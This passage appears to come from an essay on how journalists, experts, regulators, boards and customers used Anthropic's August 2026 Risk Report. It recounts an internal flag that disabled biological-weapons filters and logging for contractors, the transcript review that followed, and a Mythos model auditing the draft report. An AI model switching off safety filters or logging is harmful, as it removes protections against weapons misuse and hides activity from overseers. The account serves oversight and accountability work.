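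Journalists used the public August Risk Report to write different stories. The Next Web reported that most outlets led with the higher rating for misalignment, but its own story led with a lapse described in Section 4. A flag meant for internal use had turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for about 50,000 contractors. The flag had also turned off logging, so the conversations could be found later only by going back to the raw transcripts.

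Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to check what people had typed in the affected conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The report gave enough detail for The Next Web to present both the lapse and the evidence that it had probably done little harm.

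The lapse also led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for the period of the February report from "very low" to "low", because that report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists published the next day, pointed out this quiet revision. Outside readers could not have caught the problem in February, because the February report contained nothing about it.

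Anthropic also gave an instance of Mythos 5 far more access than any outsider had, including the company's internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report left out or misrepresented anything. The model produced a review in 24 minutes. The review described the section it examined as largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the complete redaction of an incident it described as especially informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them alongside the report. A Claude model has an obvious conflict of interest in judging claims about Claude models, but this shows how quickly a reader with access to the sources can find omissions.

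### Regulators, boards and customers

Except for METR, the expert readers above worked mainly from public versions. They also chose to spend days or months on the task. Their reviews are good evidence of what a determined specialist can find, but weak evidence of how these documents work for people who must use them to make decisions.

Regulators in the EU and California read these documents mostly out of public view, so outsiders can't tell whether an official has ever changed a decision after reading one.

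Little is public about how boards have used these documents either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so for the August report when it was published. Zvi thought the Trust should demand one next time. It would be useful to know whether its members found the report convincing or didn't have time to arrange a review.

None of this evidence covers customers. A hospital choosing a model might read the system card, rely on a supplier's summary or ask for a guarantee in the contract. A published account of one such purchase that recorded which documents the buyer opened and which links it followed would be more informative about ordinary readers than another expert review.
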